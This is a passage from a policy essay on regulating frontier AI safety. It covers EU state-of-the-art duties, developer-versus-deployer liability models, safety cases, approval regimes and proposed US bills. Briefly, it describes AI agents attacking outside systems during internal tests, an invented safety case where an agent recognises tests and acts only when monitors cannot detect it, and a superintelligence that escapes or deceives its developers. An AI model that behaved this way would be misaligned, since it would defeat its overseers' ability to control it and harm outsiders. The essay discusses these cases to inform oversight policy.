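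The Code also includes mathematical safety guarantees, the aim of Dalrymple and colleagues' programme, among its eight examples of safeguards, along with data filtering and monitoring of inputs and outputs. Developers don't have to use them, but one that did could cite the list.

### How a method becomes a legal expectation

Signing the Code gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Code itself states that this is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 gives stronger protection to companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These companies get a presumption of conformity, so the regulator must assume they comply with the duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. Until such a standard exists, companies can rely on the Code.

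In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to explain how they comply with the law, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta can therefore choose different methods, but it has to explain more about how it complies.

Anthropic's latest filter for dangerous requests, the two-stage design with a probe, shows how a new method might move through this system. Anthropic has already published the design, so officials would next have to decide whether it is the state of the art. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to do this, or how to settle competing claims. They propose three criteria,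 based on earlier EU law:

- **Availability:** Companies can feasibly adopt the method. The filter probably qualifies, although each developer would have to train its own probe.
- **Proportionality:** The method strikes a good balance between effectiveness and burden. With an added computing cost of about 1%, this is fairly easy to argue.
- **Verifiability:** Independent experts can check the claims. The filter is weakest here, because all the published figures come from Anthropic's own models.

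If a university and a rival developer reproduced the result, under the proposal they would send their evidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office would assess it, with help from a panel of independent scientists where necessary, and announce the new state of the art. The Future Society, a think tank that co-wrote the memo, also recommends a register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. These ideas are sensible but are still proposals.

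Signatories would then have to respond, because they must keep their safety frameworks up to date with the state of the art and reassess them at least every 12 months. They must also record why they chose a method and show the AI Office their reasons on request. A developer that kept an older filter could argue that the filter blocks just as many dangerous answers, or that its model has too little knowledge of biology to need a better one. If neither were true, the developer would have trouble justifying its choice.

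Once most large developers used the new filter, it would be best practice in the Code's sense, and probably an "industry-consensus best practice" in California's. Developers in California, New York and Illinois would have to describe how they take account of such practices, but they wouldn't have to adopt the filter. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would link state duties to EU rules more directly, by treating a developer as having met certain duties if it had written a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

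### Where the process can stall

If outside teams needed six months to reproduce the filter and the AI Office took another six to assess it, a developer that had just finished its yearly review might not respond until two years after publication. Anthropic replaced its first design within a year, and at that rate the slowest developers would be adopting a filter that was already two versions old.

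The Code is harder to change than a register would be. Its drafters wanted emergency updates only in very rare cases, and wanted the AI Office to issue guidance on new developments between updates. Under California's SB 53, a state department will recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers, and the legislature would have to act on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that SB 53 "lacks updateability" and argued that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce standards. New York's regulator can issue rules, though the examples the law gives concern reporting and publication.

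A new method may also fail to become accepted best practice because no company wants to adopt it first. If a safer way of training added 5% to annual running costs of $10 billion, the first company to use it would pay an extra $500 million a year while its rivals paid nothing extra. The rivals could then say that the industry had not accepted the method as best practice. Basing the decision on independent experts' views, as Eder and colleagues suggest, would allow a method to qualify before companies adopt it. However, few experts outside the companies can test a method on a frontier model, so they may have little evidence on which to judge it.

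Companies also help decide what counts as good practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, but the signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure companies apply it consistently. Employees of large companies sit on the committees that write European standards. They know the subject better than most officials do, which is a good reason to include them, but their employers can gain from having their own methods written into a standard. If a filter cost its inventor $100 million a year and its rivals $500 million, the inventor would benefit from making it compulsory even if a cheaper one worked as well.

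An early method can become hard to replace once it is on an official list. A company that uses a listed method has little to prove, while one that prefers another method needs evidence. Suppose a listed chatbot filter fails once in 1,000 attempts and a new one fails once in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the new filter is better, a company would need about 37,000 trials of each. If each trial were a question costing ten cents, the comparison would cost about $7,400. If each were a day-long agent task costing $100, it would cost $7.4 million. Lists are therefore more likely to hold back new ways of controlling agents than new filters for chatbots.

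### Whether the duty encourages research

A duty to follow the state of the art spreads methods that somebody has already found. It could either encourage or discourage the search for new ones. In the earlier example, the company expected a return of $50 million from an exploratory project with a 5% chance of success. If a successful method then became compulsory and cost the company $300 million to use, the expected return would fall to $35 million. The company might also decide not to publish a costly method, because officials could then ask why it wasn't using the method.

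On the other hand, rivals would need the method too. If the company could license it to them and keep 25% of its value to society instead of 10%, the exploratory project's expected return would rise to $125 million. That would leave $25 million after costs, compared with $8 million from the incremental project. Makers of catalysts were in a similar position once the emission limits applied to every car. But rivals can copy a training method more easily than a catalyst, so the duty alone probably won't make most exploratory AI safety research profitable.

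### "By design" duties in other fields

Since 2018, Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to build data protection into the way they handle personal data, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. The duty is broad, and regulators have enforced it mainly after something went wrong. In 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25, after outsiders had used Facebook's tools for finding contacts to collect data on about 533 million people. By then the design fault was fairly easy to name, but an inspector applying the same duty a few years earlier might not have picked out that feature.

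Article 25 applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data, not to the company that wrote the software. A hospital is responsible for a badly designed records system even if it had no say in the design. The regulation only encourages software makers to keep data protection in mind.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts the duty on manufacturers instead. They must design secure products if those products contain software, supply them with secure default settings and sell none with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The design duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well they work. Manufacturers can follow established methods, such as automatic security updates, but AI developers have no established methods for making a model's behaviour reliably safe.

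American regulators have imposed a milder duty on chemical plants. Since 2008, New Jersey has required plants that hold large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to review inherently safer technology, the approach Trevor Kletz proposed. A plant can reject an alternative as infeasible, but it has to explain why. The EPA introduced a similar federal review in 2017 for refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers, and repealed it in 2019. In 2024 it brought the review back and required some plants to adopt at least one additional safeguard. In March 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, more than two years before plants had to finish their first reviews.

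An AI law could use the same approach. Before training a new model, a developer would list the safer methods it had considered, such as filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data, and explain why it had rejected any of them. An inspector could check this much more easily than the quality of a research project. The explanations would also give regulators cost estimates they currently lack. However, a developer could reject a method that nobody has shown to work by truthfully writing that there was no evidence for it. Such a review is therefore most useful for methods like data filtering, which work on small models but still need a trial at frontier scale.

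### Developers or the businesses that use their models

Many companies adapt a frontier model for a particular purpose, such as answering patients' questions. A government could place safety duties on these specialists, on the developer of the underlying model, or on both. One argument for regulating the specialists is that they know how people will use the product.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak rule for specialists alone can make the final product less safe. In their model, the developer first brings the technology to a certain level of safety, and a specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, their profits are:

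- developer's profit = δ × r × (final safety) − c₀ × (safety added by the developer)²
- specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × (final safety) − c₁ × (safety added by the specialist)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and c₀ and c₁ describe how expensive safety is for each company. The squares mean that each further unit costs more than the last.

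Suppose r is 8, the companies split the revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Without regulation, each company adds two units of safety, because a third would cost more than the extra revenue. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
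| Specialist must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Developer must reach 2.5 and specialist 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.75 | 13.75 |

The rule in the second row requires less safety than the market already provided, yet it makes the product less safe. It guarantees that the specialist will bring the product up to 3.5 whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop spending on safety and still receive half the revenue. The specialist then has to do all the work and keeps only a small profit.

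If both companies face rules, neither can leave the work to the other, and in this example both earn more than they did without regulation. A stricter rule for the specialist alone could also raise safety. But if the specialist had to reach 5, the developer would contribute just enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist would earn almost nothing.

Laufer and colleagues found the harmful effect in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have spent something on safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find it in a different model, where one developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. Accidents cost these businesses money, and both they and the developer can pay for more safety training to make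 accidents less likely.

In Tsoy's model, each agency has a target for total safety training and makes up whatever the developer leaves out. If the target is 100 units and the developer supplies the equivalent of 60, each agency adds 40. If a rule made the developer supply 80, each agency would add only 20 and the total would stay at 100. Such a rule would make the chatbots safer only if it required more than 100 units from the developer. A lower requirement could still save money, because the developer's training benefits every agency. A rule requiring the agencies to reach 120 would raise the total to at least that level, and the developer would not cut its own spending in response.

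Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simplified costs and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on their shares before the developer decides how much to spend, so a developer that skimps on safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, and a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Weak rules for specialists would therefore be more dangerous where customers sign long contracts before they know how safe the next AI model will be.

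Both models support placing some of the duty on developers. Tsoy found that the developer may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the resulting benefit, which is the spillover problem on a smaller scale. But very strict rules reduced profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Neither model describes catastrophic risks well. Tsoy explicitly leaves them out and assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume that greater safety earns more revenue. Customers may pay nothing extra for protection against a rare disaster that mostly harms outsiders, and then neither company has much reason to do more than the law requires.

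There is also a practical reason to regulate developers. A hospital can restrict what its chatbot may do and check its answers, but only the developer can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data or change the rewards used to train the model. A duty to build AI that is safe by design therefore has to fall on developers.

### Regulating companies or models

A law can attach the developer's duties to particular models or to the company as a whole. The European rules start from the model. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations applies to each model, and under the Code a model that is no riskier than one already assessed can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation. The American state laws combine the two approaches, using the size of a model to identify frontier developers and the company's revenue to decide which of them need a framework.

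The case for regulating companies rather than individual models is strongest for research, because companies run the research programmes. A duty to look for better safety methods shouldn't lapse in a year when a company releases only minor updates. Many safety practices are also shared across models, including security, incident reporting and the way staff raise concerns. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would have applied too late. California's law and the European Code both cover risks from models that companies use internally.

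Company-based rules may also stay effective for longer than fixed computing thresholds. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power and fall below the threshold, even though its staff and budget hadn't changed. A regulator could base the duty on total spending on AI research and computing power, which would be harder to reduce while remaining competitive.

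The main weakness of this approach is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue of $400 million and a model above the threshold must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but needs no safety framework. California's legislators recognised that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, which could require another law. A large company might also try to move its riskiest work into a smaller one. SB 53 makes this harder by combining the revenue of companies under common control, but an independent start-up with a large investor could still fall outside the rule.

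It seems best to use both a spending threshold and a test of a model's abilities. Duties to do research, keep records and give reviewers access could apply to any company that spends above a certain amount on frontier AI. Duties about a model's design could apply to any model with dangerous abilities, even one built by a start-up with no revenue.

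## Could developers have to prove safety before release?

Suppose that after months of testing, experts put the chance that a new model could cause a catastrophe at 10%. An official who had to prove the model dangerous before blocking it would fail, and so would a developer that had to prove it safe before releasing it. Whether the model could be released would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. The American state laws leave that burden with the government.

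Putting the burden of proof on developers would indirectly require them to do safety research. The law would bar developers from releasing a model they can't show is safe, and they would have to work out how to show it. It wouldn't specify research projects or budgets.

### When ignorance costs the company money

American chemical law shows how much it matters what happens when a regulator doesn't act. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing within 90 days. The company didn't have to run any tests first, and a test that found a danger could only hurt the company. In 2005 the GAO reported that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can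 make it.

By the same logic, if a company expected no other income from the $100 million exploratory project with a 5% chance of success, the project would be worth attempting only if the fine for failing to find a safer method exceeded $2 billion. Refusing to approve a model works like a fine equal to the profit the company would have made on it, except that the government doesn't have to collect anything. If that profit is $5 billion, a project with a 5% chance of winning approval is worth $250 million to the company, two and a half times its cost. Each additional project is worth slightly less, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. The company would stop after eighteen projects, which together would have about a 60% chance of at least one success.

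But a company could also get its model approved without doing the research. If spending $100 million on lobbying had a 10% chance of weakening the standard enough for the model to pass, it would be worth $500 million, twice as much as the best research project. A company might also wait for a rival to find a method and then copy it, though the rival would have the market to itself in the meantime.

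### A short safety case

Companies in several dangerous industries have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case describes where and how people will use the system, presents evidence such as test results, and explains why that evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

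Here is an invented example:

- **Context:** An AI agent writes software for business customers, in a sandbox and under a monitor, for a million sessions a year.
- **Claim:** The chance that the agent damages an outsider's system in a given year is at most 0.1%.
- **Argument:** Damage requires the agent to attempt an attack, the monitor to miss it and the sandbox to let it through.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Can present science support it? |
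|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an attack in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 test sessions without an attempt | **No**, because nobody can show that a capable agent will behave in use as it did in tests |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 attempts | 300 staged attacks, all caught | Yes, for known kinds of attack |
| The sandbox lets through at most 1 in 1,000 of the attempts that the monitor misses | 3,000 staged escapes, all blocked | Yes, for known kinds of flaw |

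Multiplying the three rates gives one damaging attack in a billion sessions, or a 0.1% chance in a year of a million sessions, so the claim seems to hold. But if the agent recognised the tests and attempted attacks in 1 in 100 real sessions, the yearly chance of damage would be about 10%. If it also learned to act only when the monitor couldn't detect it, it would damage about ten outside systems a year.

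A developer can avoid the unsupported step by showing that its model couldn't do the damage even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, and it is the easiest kind to support. Once a model can do the damage, the developer has to argue that its controls would stop the model. If the model might defeat the controls, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy. After the break-ins of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could use an inability argument about hacking. A duty to prove safety would therefore require little of companies with weak models and more of frontier developers as their models improved, with no change to the rule.

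### Why approval works for drugs

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe. At first, an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to wait for approval and to prove in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. The FDA also reviewed older drugs by the new standard. By 1984 it had ruled on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective.

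Since the 1940s, medical researchers had been running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so Congress did not have to force anyone to invent a method of proof. Companies knew what kind of study to run and had a reasonable chance of passing. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and profits from approved drugs pay for the failures.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered a similar system for frontier models in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would not suit AI well. The product is hard to define because several companies may contribute to it, and nobody understands the possible harms well enough to estimate how likely they are. The harms may also spread from one system to others. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience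 with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of these problems.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | Patients get the same pill that volunteers took in the trial | Developers update models, and customers add tools and instructions |
| A safe way to start small | A few dozen volunteers take low doses | Agents have attacked outsiders during internal tests |
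| An agreed method of proof | Randomised trials | None for behaviour in new situations |
| Harm mostly limited to users | Usually | Not in a catastrophe |
| Enough expert reviewers | Thousands of FDA staff | Government institutes that compete with developers for staff |

A regulator could require a new review after major updates, since the product keeps changing, and could hire more reviewers. The lack of a method for proving safety is much harder to fix. Because there is no safe way to start small, a regulator would have to review a model before its developer began risky internal tests. Drug companies similarly need the FDA's permission before they give an experimental drug to the first volunteer, not only before they sell it.

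### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, though, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

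Only the MONITOR Act clearly moves the burden of proof to developers. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and private organisations would do the checking. In September, Schiff had described truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

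Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer has no fixed level of safety to prove. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, under the version introduced in July, only very large developers would have had auditors judge whether their safety practices were adequate. Other large developers would have needed a certificate that they were following a framework of their choice. The July version also gave a new Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks and rules for licensing auditors, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

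The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require AI models to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test the models before internal as well as public use. Maloy wants companies to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders.

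Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, mainly because it could slow development itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, could make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would give researchers more time to prove a model safe before a more capable one made it obsolete, though the limit wouldn't itself prove that any model is safe.

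Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but until the rest of the law applied, the government would have to notice a danger and act on it.

| Proposal | Standard the model must meet | Who checks | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Independent organisations | Nothing, since release needs approval |
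| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | A government decision |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | A failed standard or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | No federal standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court order |

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the evaluators would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to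 offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft also puts a heavy burden of proof on the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

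In the example at the start, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the department would probably lose. The draft would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because officials who can block any model without explanation could use that power to punish companies they dislike. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a capricious administration has targeted. But a law could let officials suspend a model for a few weeks and then require them to justify the suspension to a judge, which would protect the developer from abuse without leaving the model in use during the case. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would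 revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

### What the White House already asks for

The Trump administration has moved towards approval without a new law. In September 2026 it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). By mid-October the White House's AI task force had formally adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

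In early December the Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

An informal system can start much sooner than SAFE's 18 months. But under it, developers don't know what they have to prove, and an administration can suddenly change its demands or drop them. A company deciding whether to spend $1.8 billion on eighteen exploratory projects would want to know that the standard will still exist when the research is finished.

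### Evidence before release in Britain

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the British government's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. The institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release and of any power to stop deployment. It also calls for stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the case for requiring proof of safety beforehand is especially strong.

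The committee also says Britain may need a statutory duty for AI developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would let developers choose how to prevent harm, and would apply both before and after release. But if this duty were the only requirement, regulators might enforce it mainly after something had gone wrong, as they have with Article 25 of the EU's data protection law. If regulators also asked for a safety case before release, they could see how a developer intended to meet the duty.

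The committee's list of gaps also includes a definition of acceptable risk. A developer can't prove that a model is safe enough until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. In the invented safety case, the developer chose the 0.1% limit itself. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should make these decisions. That seems right, since most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

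### Bans until someone proves safety

The strictest proposals would require proof of safety before development instead of before release. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

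The argument for requiring proof of safety before training starts is that the training run itself could be dangerous, since a superintelligent system might escape or deceive its developer before anyone could review it. A check before sale is soon enough for an ordinary product because most of its hazards appear only when people use it.

A ban of this kind would give companies much less reason to pay for research than an approval system. An approval system lets the developer that finds a safe method sell its model first, whereas the ban in the Statement would end for everyone once scientists in general were convinced. If five developers shared the $5 billion profit equally, the exploratory project would be worth only $50 million to the one that paid $100 million for it. Governments would probably have to fund the research themselves. They would also need a way to decide when scientists had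 reached a consensus, which could be difficult because the researchers in TASTE rarely agreed with one another.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. A list of traits gives inspectors something to look for before anyone has built a superintelligence. But a longer list will catch more ordinary systems, and Reason argues that the bill would already cover existing ones.

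### If nobody can pass

A duty to prove safety could become an unintended ban on highly capable agents. If nobody can support the step in the safety argument about the agent's behaviour, no such agent will get approval, however much its developer spends. People who think the risk is high may see this as the law working properly, while others will object that it keeps a useful product off the market.

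Developers could still make a more limited safety claim. The company in the invented safety case could offer its agent only to a few hundred vetted customers, with no internet connection, and argue that the agent would be harmless even if it misbehaved. Approval for limited uses would bring in revenue and experience while the research continued. The company would also learn how much more it could earn by solving the harder problem.

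A greater danger is that the regulator will weaken the standard. Regulators gave carmakers more time when none of them could meet the emission limits, and an AI regulator would face similar pressure if every new model failed. It might then approve models on weak evidence, and the public would wrongly believe they had been proven safe. The regulator could avoid this by labelling each such approval a waiver, publishing its reasons and setting an expiry date.

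### Paper compliance

Companies may also learn to write convincing safety cases for unsafe systems. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had not properly identified the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork rather than a search for what might go wrong.

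AI safety claims still rely on evaluations by the developer or by vendors it chooses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on a similar arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

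This is strong evidence for assigning auditors, although measuring smoke is much easier than judging a safety case. It also raises doubts about the White House's December deadline, because a developer with less than a month to hire an auditor will probably choose one it already knows. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that there is no independent private market for checking AI systems yet, and that the government must do the checking itself until there is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

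A regulator could also pay a second team to write the case that the system is dangerous. Both teams would have the same access to the model. A reviewer who isn't an expert can often learn more from the points where the teams disagree than from a long document by one side.

### Delay

People go without a new model's benefits while it is being reviewed. Suppose a model would be worth $20 billion a year to society and its review takes three months. The delay costs $5 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by at least half a percentage point. A full review probably wouldn't be worthwhile for a model that's only slightly more capable than an approved one, so a short form of review would make sense.

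Developers often ask for a deadline after which they may proceed. The Institute for Security and Technology examined one such proposal, which would make evaluation before release compulsory but let the requirement lapse if CAISI didn't finish in time. It warned that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to do the evaluations. Letting the requirement lapse would bring back the old default for new chemicals, and developers would benefit from an overworked regulator. By contrast, the FDA doesn't approve a drug just because it misses a target date. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the agency's reviewers, and the agency has committed to target dates for its reviews.

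British MPs also argue that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. They cite estimates that AI could eventually add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Approval could speed up adoption among hospitals and banks, which have to justify their choice of software, but it might do little for consumers, who already use chatbots widely.

### Relocation

A developer could move abroad to avoid a strict law. A government can reduce the incentive to move by regulating sales in its territory, wherever the company is based. Foreign drug companies, for instance, need FDA approval to sell in the United States. Few AI developers would give up the American or European market to avoid a review.

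A rule about sales doesn't prevent accidents during training or internal use in another country. It also does little about open-weight models that people download from abroad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most leading models, and that Chinese models are increasingly open-weight. It has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

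This objection is weaker for the United States, where several of the leading developers have their staff and much of their computing power. Moving abroad would take these developers years and might expose them to export controls. But American restrictions could still help Chinese competitors catch up, which would be a drawback if Chinese developers were less careful. An agreement between the two countries would remove most of that drawback.

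### American law

Congress could create an approval system for AI, but the law would have to be explicit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political importance. A statute such as MONITOR would provide that permission. If the White House instead tried to block a model under an old law written for another purpose, it would be much more exposed to a legal challenge.

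Developers might also argue that a model's code or output is speech, and that courts rarely let the government require people to get permission before they speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel ruled against requiring licences to publish encryption code. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling on the point. The speech argument would be strongest for a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights. It seems weaker for an agent that operates computers, because the government would be regulating what a product does.

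NetChoice, a trade group, objected that the audits in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint about pesticide data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that a company that submits data in return for permission to sell a product, knowing how the government may use the data, can't demand compensation for that use later. But if the government has promised secrecy, breaking that promise may amount to taking the company's property.

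Courts would treat a refusal differently depending on who had the burden of proof. When a drug company challenges the FDA, judges mostly ask whether the agency reasonably found the company's evidence insufficient, and they defer considerably to agencies on scientific facts. In *International Harvester*, by contrast, the EPA had to show that its own prediction about car emissions was reliable, and it lost. A legislature that wants developers to prove safety should therefore say explicitly that missing evidence is a sufficient reason to refuse.

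### New designs and familiar ones

An approval system could encourage developers to build new kinds of AI or lock in the present kind, depending largely on how strict it is. Suppose an ordinary model has an 80% chance of passing a lenient review and a 2% chance of passing a strict one. A new design with a strong safety argument has only a 20% chance of working, but would pass either review if it did. If an approved model earns $5 billion in profit, the new design's expected profit is $1 billion under either review, while the ordinary model's falls from $4 billion under the lenient review to $100 million under the strict one.

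Reviewers can cancel this advantage by taking longer over an unfamiliar design. If an extra year of review let competitors catch up and cut the profit to $500 million, the new design would be worth only $100 million too. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found such delays in the approval of medical devices. The first device of a new type spent about seven months, or roughly a third, longer in review than the second. The problem has been worse in nuclear power. American regulators based their rules on water-cooled reactors, and in December 2023 they issued the first construction permit for any other kind in more than 50 years.

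AI evaluators likewise have the most practice with chatbots and agents built in the usual way. An established developer can also show them records of billions of past conversations, while a new system like LawZero's Scientist AI would have none. If the regulator accepted only test scores and usage records, it might reject a machine-checked proof about a new system, although the proof could be better evidence.

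A regulator could let developers choose what kind of evidence to submit, and begin working with the designers of unusual systems long before they apply. It should also avoid charging the first applicant for the time reviewers spend learning about a new kind of system. The US nuclear regulator bills companies for its reviewers' time, so the first company with an unusual reactor pays for what the reviewers learn, and later companies benefit for free. Congress reduced the hourly rate for advanced reactors in 2024, and an AI regulator could waive its fees entirely for the first system of each new kind.

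## Could courts and insurers make safer designs compulsory?

Courts can penalise a maker for an unsafe design even where no regulator reviews it. If a product injures someone and the maker could have sold a safer version, the injured person can sue for damages. Once one maker loses such a case, the others have good reason to adopt the safer version. Published research on a safer design can therefore lead to a legal duty to use it without any new regulation, though usually only after somebody has been harmed.

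### Design defects and the tugs without radios

In much of the United States, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design" and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out this test in 1998. The alternative has to be practical and affordable, but it doesn't have to be on sale yet, as long as an expert can show that the maker could have built it.

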